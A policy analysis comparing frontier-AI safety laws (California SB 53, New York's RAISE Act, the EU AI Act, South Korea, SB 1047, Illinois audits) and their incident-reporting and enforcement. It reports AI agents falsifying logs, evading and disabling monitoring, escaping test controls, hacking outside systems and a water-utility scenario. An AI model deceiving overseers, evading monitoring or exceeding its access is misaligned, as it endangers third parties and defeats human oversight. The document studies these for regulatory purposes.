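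Whistleblower protection is strong for the people it covers. A developer cannot punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

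But these rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The title slightly overstates the problem, because other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly leaves intact. They have less protection if they report something dangerous but lawful.

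Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, cut from $10 million in an earlier draft. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could owe it, one with revenue just above $500 million.

### How New York differs

When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already gone further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. Under the compromise MultiState describes, she would sign the original bill, and legislators would then amend it to adopt most of the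 Californian text. The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026 according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, removed the ban on releasing risky models.

Accounts of the law give different starting dates, largely because the 2025 text was to take effect 90 days after it became law and the amendment changed this to 1 January 2027. New York's duties are therefore not yet in force. The codified version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has the 2027 date, as did Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) on 10 November.

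| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | How the company "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject |
| Ordinary incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
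| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Three months, or one the company specifies | Three months, or one the state agrees to |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No |
| Power to add reporting duties by regulation | No | Yes |
| Registration | No | Every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First public summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

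New York's rulemaking power may matter more than its faster deadline, though the deadline is the most visible difference between the laws. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will administer New York's law. The bill text published by the New York State Senate lets the office consider additional reporting and publication requirements, such as more information after an incident or copies of companies' frameworks. California's OES can make rules about which federal reporting standards count as equivalent to the state's own, but SB 53 gives it no comparable power to add duties.

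New York also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This differs from a safety licence because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the act gives the office no grounds for rejecting a company because its model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

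### One incident under both laws

Suppose it is February 2027 and both laws are in force. A large developer in San Francisco sells a frontier model to customers in both states. It also uses the model as an agent on its own research computers, for work that is not part of a test. On Monday 1 February, an engineer notices something wrong with the agent's logs.

| Time | What the company knows | California | New York |
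|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The agent's logs do not match its network traffic | No duty yet | No duty yet |
| Monday 15:00 | The agent falsified its logs to hide attempts to break into a water company | 15 days begin | 72 hours begin |
| Tuesday 05:00 | The agent has reached the controls that set chlorine doses, and may still have access | Tell an appropriate authority by 05:00 on Wednesday | The same |
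| Thursday 15:00 | The agent is offline and the water is safe | Nothing due yet | Report due at the new office |
| Tuesday 16 February | The investigation is mostly complete | Report due at OES | The company may amend its report |

By Monday afternoon the company has good reason to think that the fourth kind of incident has occurred, because the agent deceived its developer to escape monitoring and was trying to enter a system that thousands of people depend on. The company still has to judge whether this shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer would assume it does. Another might wait, arguing that a failed break-in proves little, though that argument is much harder to make by Tuesday morning.

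One call to the police or the agency responsible for drinking water would probably meet the 24-hour duty in both states. Each state requires a short written report that gives the date of the event, explains why it qualifies, describes it briefly, and states whether it involved internal use of the model.

Neither act requires the developer to warn the water company, which most needs to know. Neither requires a public announcement, and both exempt the reports from public-records law. Residents might first learn of the incident in early 2028, when the states publish anonymised totals. Other laws may require a quicker warning, and the police would presumably warn the company.

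The agent might instead have left its logs alone but broken into the water company's billing database and copied customers' details. If nobody was hurt, the developer was not deceived, and the losses were far below $1 billion, neither law would require the developer to report the incident.

### The first eleven months of SB 53

Developers publish their frameworks on their own websites and do not have to file them with the state, so SB 53 creates no official register. Incident reports are confidential, and OES need not produce its first summary until 1 January 2027, so outsiders cannot tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported.

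The first public accusation came in February 2026, when The Midas Project said that OpenAI had violated the act by releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cyber capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the model's safety report had clarified ambiguous wording in the framework, Fortune (2026) reported. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there is no public sign that it took the matter further.

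The dispute shows a practical problem with letting companies write their own rules. OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence and then explained what it had meant. A court wouldn't have to accept that explanation, but an attorney general would hesitate to base the first case under a new law on an ambiguous sentence. On the other hand, The Midas Project could make its accusation only because it had the framework and the safety report to compare.

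The Hugging Face attack was a more serious test of SB 53. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state concluded that the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining ground for reporting was deception of the developer. OpenAI's agents evaded its controls, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not escape. But the state would have needed to show that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake.

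A later disclosure looks closer to the fourth category. Boone notes that in early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents used deception and the risk was high enough, OpenAI had to tell OES. Reports to OES are confidential, so the public cannot find out whether it did.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, including conduct that could breach an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face incident but not the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, because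 it protects only third parties. However, OpenAI separately asked for stronger internal security requirements.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws older than SB 53. The heading of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could in principle help to show that a business practice was unlawful, but the case does not depend on one.

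The older laws suit California's purposes better because the state mainly wants to make OpenAI change its practices, and SB 53 provides for fines but gives the attorney general no express power to require such changes. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the remedies: court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. The total fine depends on what the court counts as a violation. Counting eighty losses of control would bring it to $400,000 for the two defendants together, while counting a million misled users would bring it to $5 billion.

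The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies, which is similar to what SB 53 punishes. But SB 53 makes only a company's published framework enforceable, and does not cover its other policies unless the company misleads people about them.

The suit also indicates how much SB 53 leaves out. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed 27. Many of the others may have been trivial, but the state learned the larger number through an investigation after a cyberattack made the news, not through the reporting system it had set up for such incidents.

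### Whether companies can comply by promising little

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it requires companies only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it", and lets them change the plan as needed. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, made this criticism to Fortune while accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

He is largely right about the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave low marks to all the frameworks they scored, and SB 53 sets no minimum quality that would force the weaker ones to improve. The fines may even discourage precise promises, much as liability to investors does. The act also allows developers to withdraw even their most important promises. It was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, though Anthropic gave reasons other than the fines, so its decision isn't evidence that the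 fines led to the withdrawal.

The criticism is weaker against the rest of the act. Even a company that promises little must publish a report with each release, summarise its assessments of internal risks for the state, report incidents and avoid misleading the public. These duties address a problem that legislators had identified, which was that major developers already published frameworks but their reporting was not consistent or sufficient.

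Defenders also reply that disclosure produces evidence for later laws. John Bailey similarly argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. This is a sensible argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on the state getting the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, most of what the public knows came from Hugging Face itself, OpenAI's voluntary report and outside investigators whom OpenAI let in. SB 53 contributed mainly by failing visibly, which led OpenAI to suggest an amendment. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, there might have been no evidence to learn from.

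Singer and colleagues regard the law as a critical first step and identify some of the same gaps. They want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, build up the capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The "verify" half of the approach is less developed, since SB 53 does not give OES the power to inspect a developer's records or test a model, although the report that inspired the law recommended outside testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the act also gives officials no authority to respond if they learn that a catastrophe is about to happen.

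A wider definition of a reportable incident would strengthen the evidence argument more than stricter frameworks would. It could include the theft of weights, an escape from a test environment or an intrusion into someone else's computers, whether or not anyone was hurt. California's legislature would have to make that change, but New York's office may be able to require some of the same information by regulation once its law takes effect.

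## Laws that require developers to reduce risk: the EU AI Act and others

A company can comply fully with SB 53 and still release a dangerous model if its own framework permits the release and it describes the danger honestly. If tests show that a new model helps untrained people make a pathogen, a duty to disclose requires the company to publish a summary of that finding, whereas a duty to reduce risk requires it to add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable, and to withhold the model if the safeguards don't work. The EU AI Act contains a duty to reduce risk, South Korea has one with very weak penalties, and California nearly enacted one in 2024. None of the three measures sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

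### The EU's four duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must draw up technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A model with systemic risk brings four more duties, which Article 55 of the Act sets out. In paraphrase, the developer must:

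- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests that look for systemic risks;
- assess and mitigate those risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

California has no equivalent of the second duty, to mitigate risks. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, this duty covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. But "mitigate" could mean anything from adding a warning label to cancelling the model, and the article doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough.

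The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market by then comply. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes that the Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. This list should let outsiders see which models the duties cover.

### How the code of practice turns duties into steps

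CSIS describes the four duties as broadly worded, with the details left to a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code and the Commission published it in July 2025. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, go through its safety chapter measure by measure. A developer that has signed it and wants to release a new model does roughly the following:

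1. It writes a framework with tiers of risk, criteria for deciding which risks it will accept, and safeguards for each tier. The framework must be final at least two weeks before release, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy.
2. It identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm.
3. It gathers evidence from experts, training data and state-of-the-art tests, then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
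4. It compares the result with its criteria. If the risk is unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and go through the assessment again.
5. It monitors the model after release and reviews the framework at least once a year.

The fourth step is much like the stop rule that companies accepted at Seoul, but a regulator now holds the company's criteria and can ask why it did not follow them. The code also requires measurable tiers, so a company cannot just promise to stop at "dangerous" capabilities. But the company still decides where the tiers begin and which risks it will accept.

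The code also calls for outside evaluators, unless the developer's model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Companies objected that even this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

The code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. If an AI agent broke into a water company's billing database, the developer would probably have five days to report it under the code, but might not have to report it in California or New York.

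OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the list either.

A company that refuses to sign the code still has the four duties. Article 55 requires a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta, for example, could submit its own framework and explain how it meets the aim of each part of the code. The Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information. This is fair because they have more freedom in how they comply, but the Commission has to compare methods that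 may have little in common.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties for the first year, until its powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Corrective measures can include taking a model off the EU market. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

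The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission's concerns included how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor a model's use after release. A company that ignores a request receives another, and risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

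OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced closer questioning about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

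On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Some people think the Commission has been too passive. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Several civil society groups and researchers, in an open letter that Uuk summarises, asked EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare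 about themselves.

### The exemption for research

The outcome of the investigations may depend on whether the Act applies to the incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and lawyers told Euronews that the Act does not cover testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

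The Commission has a reasonable argument, since Article 55 explicitly mentions risks from a model's development. But the article places its duties on a model's provider, and a company may not legally become the provider of an experimental model until it puts the model on the market. The AI Act is the strictest frontier AI law in force, but if the lawyers are right, it does not cover the incident that has caused the most alarm about the technology.

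The European Commission has a stronger case for applying the Act to a model in everyday internal use than to one being tested. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal processes are exempt, but models with systemic risk are not. The Act could therefore cover an agent that escaped while doing a company's routine programming, even if it did not cover one that escaped during a test.

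The EU's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, take effect later. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, reportedly postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay does not affect the duties for frontier models.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Much of it concerns support for the industry, labels on AI-generated content, and "high-impact" uses such as healthcare and hiring. One article requires developers of systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

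On paper this is a duty to reduce risk, similar to Europe's, but the penalties are far smaller. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and a developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys the ministry's order to correct the problem. The ministry has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

The grace period makes sense for the many small firms that must work out whether their products need a label. It is harder to justify for frontier developers, most of which were already writing safety frameworks. Until fines begin, their main reasons to take the duty seriously are their reputation in South Korea and the possibility of stricter enforcement later.

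### California's SB 1047

The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024 would have gone further than either law. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training and switching off every copy of the model and its derivatives that the developer controlled, but not copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

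The developer's central duty was to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". These harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe, probably a stricter standard. Legislators changed it after objections from Anthropic and others.

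The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and hire independent auditors. CSIS notes that companies renting out large computing clusters would also have had to know who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

The attorney general could have sued a developer for damages or asked a court to order changes. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. People would have kept their ordinary legal claims against developers, but the bill did not give private citizens a new right to sue.

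Supporters included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Elon Musk. After the amendments, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set rules about national security. Open-weight developers and some academics worried that a company would be held responsible for what others did with altered versions of its model, and might stop publishing weights.

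Besides objecting to the focus on size, Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that the bill would apply strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them. This objection partly confuses use in a sensitive setting with the danger of a very capable model. Newsom also wanted rules based on empirical analysis of what AI systems could do, which was a better objection because the bill would have made companies liable for failing to control risks that nobody yet knew how to measure.

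He did not reject binding rules in general, and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But none of the newer frontier AI bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes the full shutdown requirement.

### How large the penalties are

The laws differ greatly in how much they could cost a large developer. The table uses the example of a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $95,000 a minute. For SB 1047, it also assumes that the company spent $500 million on computing for its model.

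| Law | Maximum penalty | Amount for this company | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won | About $20,000 | 13 seconds |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | About 10 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $50 million, then $150 million | 9 hours, then 26 hours |
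| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

California would have to prove 1,500 violations to reach the European maximum. The European formula can also be severe for small companies. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the alternative maximum as €15 million, which would be 15% of revenue for a developer with a turnover of €100 million.

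Suppose the large company could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a month of safety tests and releasing early. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. With a $1.5 billion fine, the company would expect to lose money by skipping the tests if it thought the chance of paying was above 1 in 15. The chance of paying that much may be lower in practice, because the Commission must discover the violation and then set a fine in proportion to its gravity and duration. Losing access to the EU market could cost much more than the fine.

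### What counts as acceptable risk

A penalty can deter a company from taking too much risk only if the company can tell how much is too much. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) compares AI rules in the EU, China and the United States and finds that none defines acceptable risk in numbers. The American frontier statutes state how many casualties make a risk catastrophic, but not how probable those casualties must be before a company has to act. In aviation, by contrast, the accepted limit on the probability of failure in a critical function such as flight control is one in a billion per hour of operation.

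For example, suppose a model could give a novice real help with a pathogen. The developer adds a filter to block dangerous answers. Testers try to get past it 10,000 times and succeed four times. A second filter would stop most of the attempts that still succeed, but it would cost $20 million a year and block some legitimate biology.

Under the EU code, whether the developer can release the model with a single filter depends first on the failure rate it accepted in its framework. A limit of one failure in 1,000 attempts would allow the release, but a limit of one in 10,000 would not. The AI Office could object that the first limit is too lax, but the Act contains no figure to support either side.

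Under SB 1047, a court would have decided after the event whether a developer had taken enough care. The bill told courts to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk. A company that used one filter when all its rivals used two would have struggled to defend itself. It would have had a better defence if no rival used two, though not a complete one, because courts sometimes find a whole industry careless.

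American judges have a well-known formula for reasonable care, from a 1947 case about a barge. A precaution is required if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the second filter cuts the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from 5 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the epidemic would cost $1 trillion. The filter is then worth 0.00004 × $1 trillion, or $40 million a year. That is twice its price, so reasonable care requires it. If both probabilities were ten times lower, the filter would be worth $4 million and the company could leave it out. Nobody can currently estimate the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic to within a factor of ten.

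Courts apply a standard of reasonable care to doctors and engineers without setting a numerical threshold in advance, and the standard has the advantage of changing as knowledge improves. But in those cases courts can draw on thousands of earlier accidents and long-established professional practice. A court judging a frontier developer would have neither, and its first case might arise from the catastrophe the law was supposed to prevent. The duty of care in a draft US Senate bill would raise the same problem.

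### A proposal for statistical certification

Levy and Perl propose separating the political decision from the technical one. A public authority would first choose an acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of inputs, ε, over which the system must meet it. A tester would then sample inputs from that range and calculate an upper limit on the system's true failure rate. The system would pass only if that limit was no higher than δ. The tester wouldn't need to see the model's weights, and anyone with access to the system could repeat the test.

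This would change the result in the pathogen case. Suppose the authority allows one failure in 1,000 and requires 99% confidence. The filter's four failures in 10,000 give a rate of 0.04%, which is below the 0.1% limit. With so few failures, however, that rate could be partly luck, and a standard calculation at 99% confidence shows that the true rate could be as high as 0.116%, so the filter would narrowly fail. The developer would have to test it more or improve it, and could no longer pass by choosing a looser limit for itself.

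Levy and Perl recommend a more elaborate method called RoMA. It makes many small random changes to an input and records how confident the model is in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. If those scores follow a bell curve, the tester can calculate how often the model would choose a wrong answer, including in cases too rare to appear in the sample. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error. Their worked example is a car's emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. This is a proof of concept, and they have not certified a real braking system.

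Very strict limits are a problem even for cars. Levy and Perl adopt aviation's limit of one in a billion and use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, for the margin of error. To get the margin down to one in a billion with 99% confidence, the bound requires

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10^-9)^2) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18

sampled images. A computer checking a billion images a second would need about 73 years. Other statistical methods need far fewer samples, but testing alone will struggle to establish that a very rare failure is rare enough.

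Frontier models raise harder problems for RoMA, which measures random failures and, as Levy and Perl state, leaves out deliberate attacks. Someone who wants help with a pathogen will search for wording that works and share it with others, so a filter that fails once in 1,000 random attempts might fail every time against a person who knows that wording. Language models also often violate RoMA's bell-curve assumption when the changes to the input are simple typing errors. In one check, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true figures, but a certificate cannot offer a formal guarantee if the assumption doesn't hold.

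The method is least suited to loss of control, because the authority has to define the range of inputs in advance. Before July 2026, that range would probably not have included 1,200 agents exchanging messages through a channel nobody meant to give them.

The first half of the proposal could be useful without the second. An authority could publish the failure rate it will tolerate for a particular safeguard against a particular set of attacks, and update the attacks as people invent new ones. Developers would then know what standard they had to meet for at least some risks, and the public could argue about whether the rate was right.

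## Outside audits, prior approval and powers to stop a model

Even where the law requires a developer to reduce risk, the developer usually tests its own model and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Legislators can take some of that judgement away from the developer in three main ways: by requiring an outside audit, by making the developer wait for official approval, or by letting an authority stop the model. An authority needs to know far more about a model to make a sensible decision to stop it than to have someone check the developer's paperwork.

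### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to make audits of large frontier developers compulsory. Its SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Most of the act follows California's and New York's laws, with the same thresholds for training compute and revenue. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out a yearly procedure:

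1. The developer hires an auditor with "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies.
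3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls and discloses conflicts of interest.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

The audit mostly establishes whether a company followed its own framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework that experts will spend 500 hours trying to get advice about pathogens out of each new model. The auditor can check that they did, and that managers read the results before releasing the model. The company passes even if 500 hours was far too few. The auditor must recommend improvements where the company deviated from the act, but those recommendations don't address whether the promise was adequate.

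The Illinois act limits the audit to its section on frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so an auditor would not have to check that the company had told the state about each one. The auditor would still look at how the company identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework has to describe that. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act.

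The state may also see no more of the audit than the public does, because when officials ask for the report, the company can still redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

If an auditor wrongly criticises a company, the damage is limited because the company can keep selling its model while it disputes the findings. Wrongly passing a company could do more damage if customers and officials took "substantially complied" to mean the model was safe.

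### Why California and New York dropped the duty

New York and California both considered compulsory outside checks before Illinois did. New York's RAISE Act originally included them, and California's legislators added them to SB 53 in July 2025. CSIS reports that neither final law kept them. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says negotiators "quietly stripped" the requirement from New York's bill after months of talks in which industry had heavy influence.

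Industry also lobbied hard in Illinois, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the opposition. Legislators also made concessions. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* describes amendments, made partly to satisfy Anthropic and Senate Republicans, that clarified auditors' qualifications, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Another amendment postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. A pending Michigan bill would also require outside checks, though CSIS thinks legislators may soften or remove them.

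### Who can audit, and who should pay

The delay until 2028 has a practical justification, because few organisations can do the audits. Latham & Watkins notes that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the required independence. The firm suggests that cybersecurity auditors could learn the subject in time. They would be well placed to check access controls and logs, but much less able to judge the quality of a company's biology tests.

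Johnson reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One of the best documented is letting a company choose and pay its auditor. In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits of industrial plants. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random selection of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

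Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, which are the crudest form of this conflict. But an auditor that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to be lenient, and it has few other potential clients. If an audit firm worked for five frontier developers on equal terms, it could lose a fifth of its business by offending one. Having the state assign auditors would help more. Licensing them, as the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would, mainly addresses competence.

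The comparison with Gujarat is limited because someone can remeasure a chimney with the same instrument, whereas two competent people may disagree about what the same safety evaluation shows. Repeat checks would still be useful for factual matters, such as whether a test took place and whether the company reported its result accurately.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two companies voluntarily gave outsiders internal access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

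OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company.

| | Illinois audit | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Statute, from 2028 | Agreement | Agreements |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary to check compliance | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within an agreed scope |
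| Publication | The company publishes a summary and a redacted report | METR's reports, without a company veto | The assessors publish independently |
| Company's control over the text | Redactions for secrets, security and public safety | Narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information; requests for delay |

METR's position at Anthropic looks stronger on paper than that of any of the four organisations at OpenAI, since wide access lets an evaluator find things that nobody thought to include in the scope. An advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that four organisations may notice different problems. The arrangement also includes a right to ask for delays, which could matter a good deal because a warning is much less useful a month after release. METR works at both companies, which helps it compare them but also shows how few organisations are available.

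Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison holds for daily access, but bank examiners work for a public authority and a bank cannot remove them. No statute requires Anthropic or OpenAI to renew these arrangements or to change anything an evaluator objects to.

### Approval before release

Under prior approval, a developer may not train, use or release a model until an authority allows it. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime run by an independent body. Congress enacted neither proposal, and the state laws passed since then require disclosure instead.

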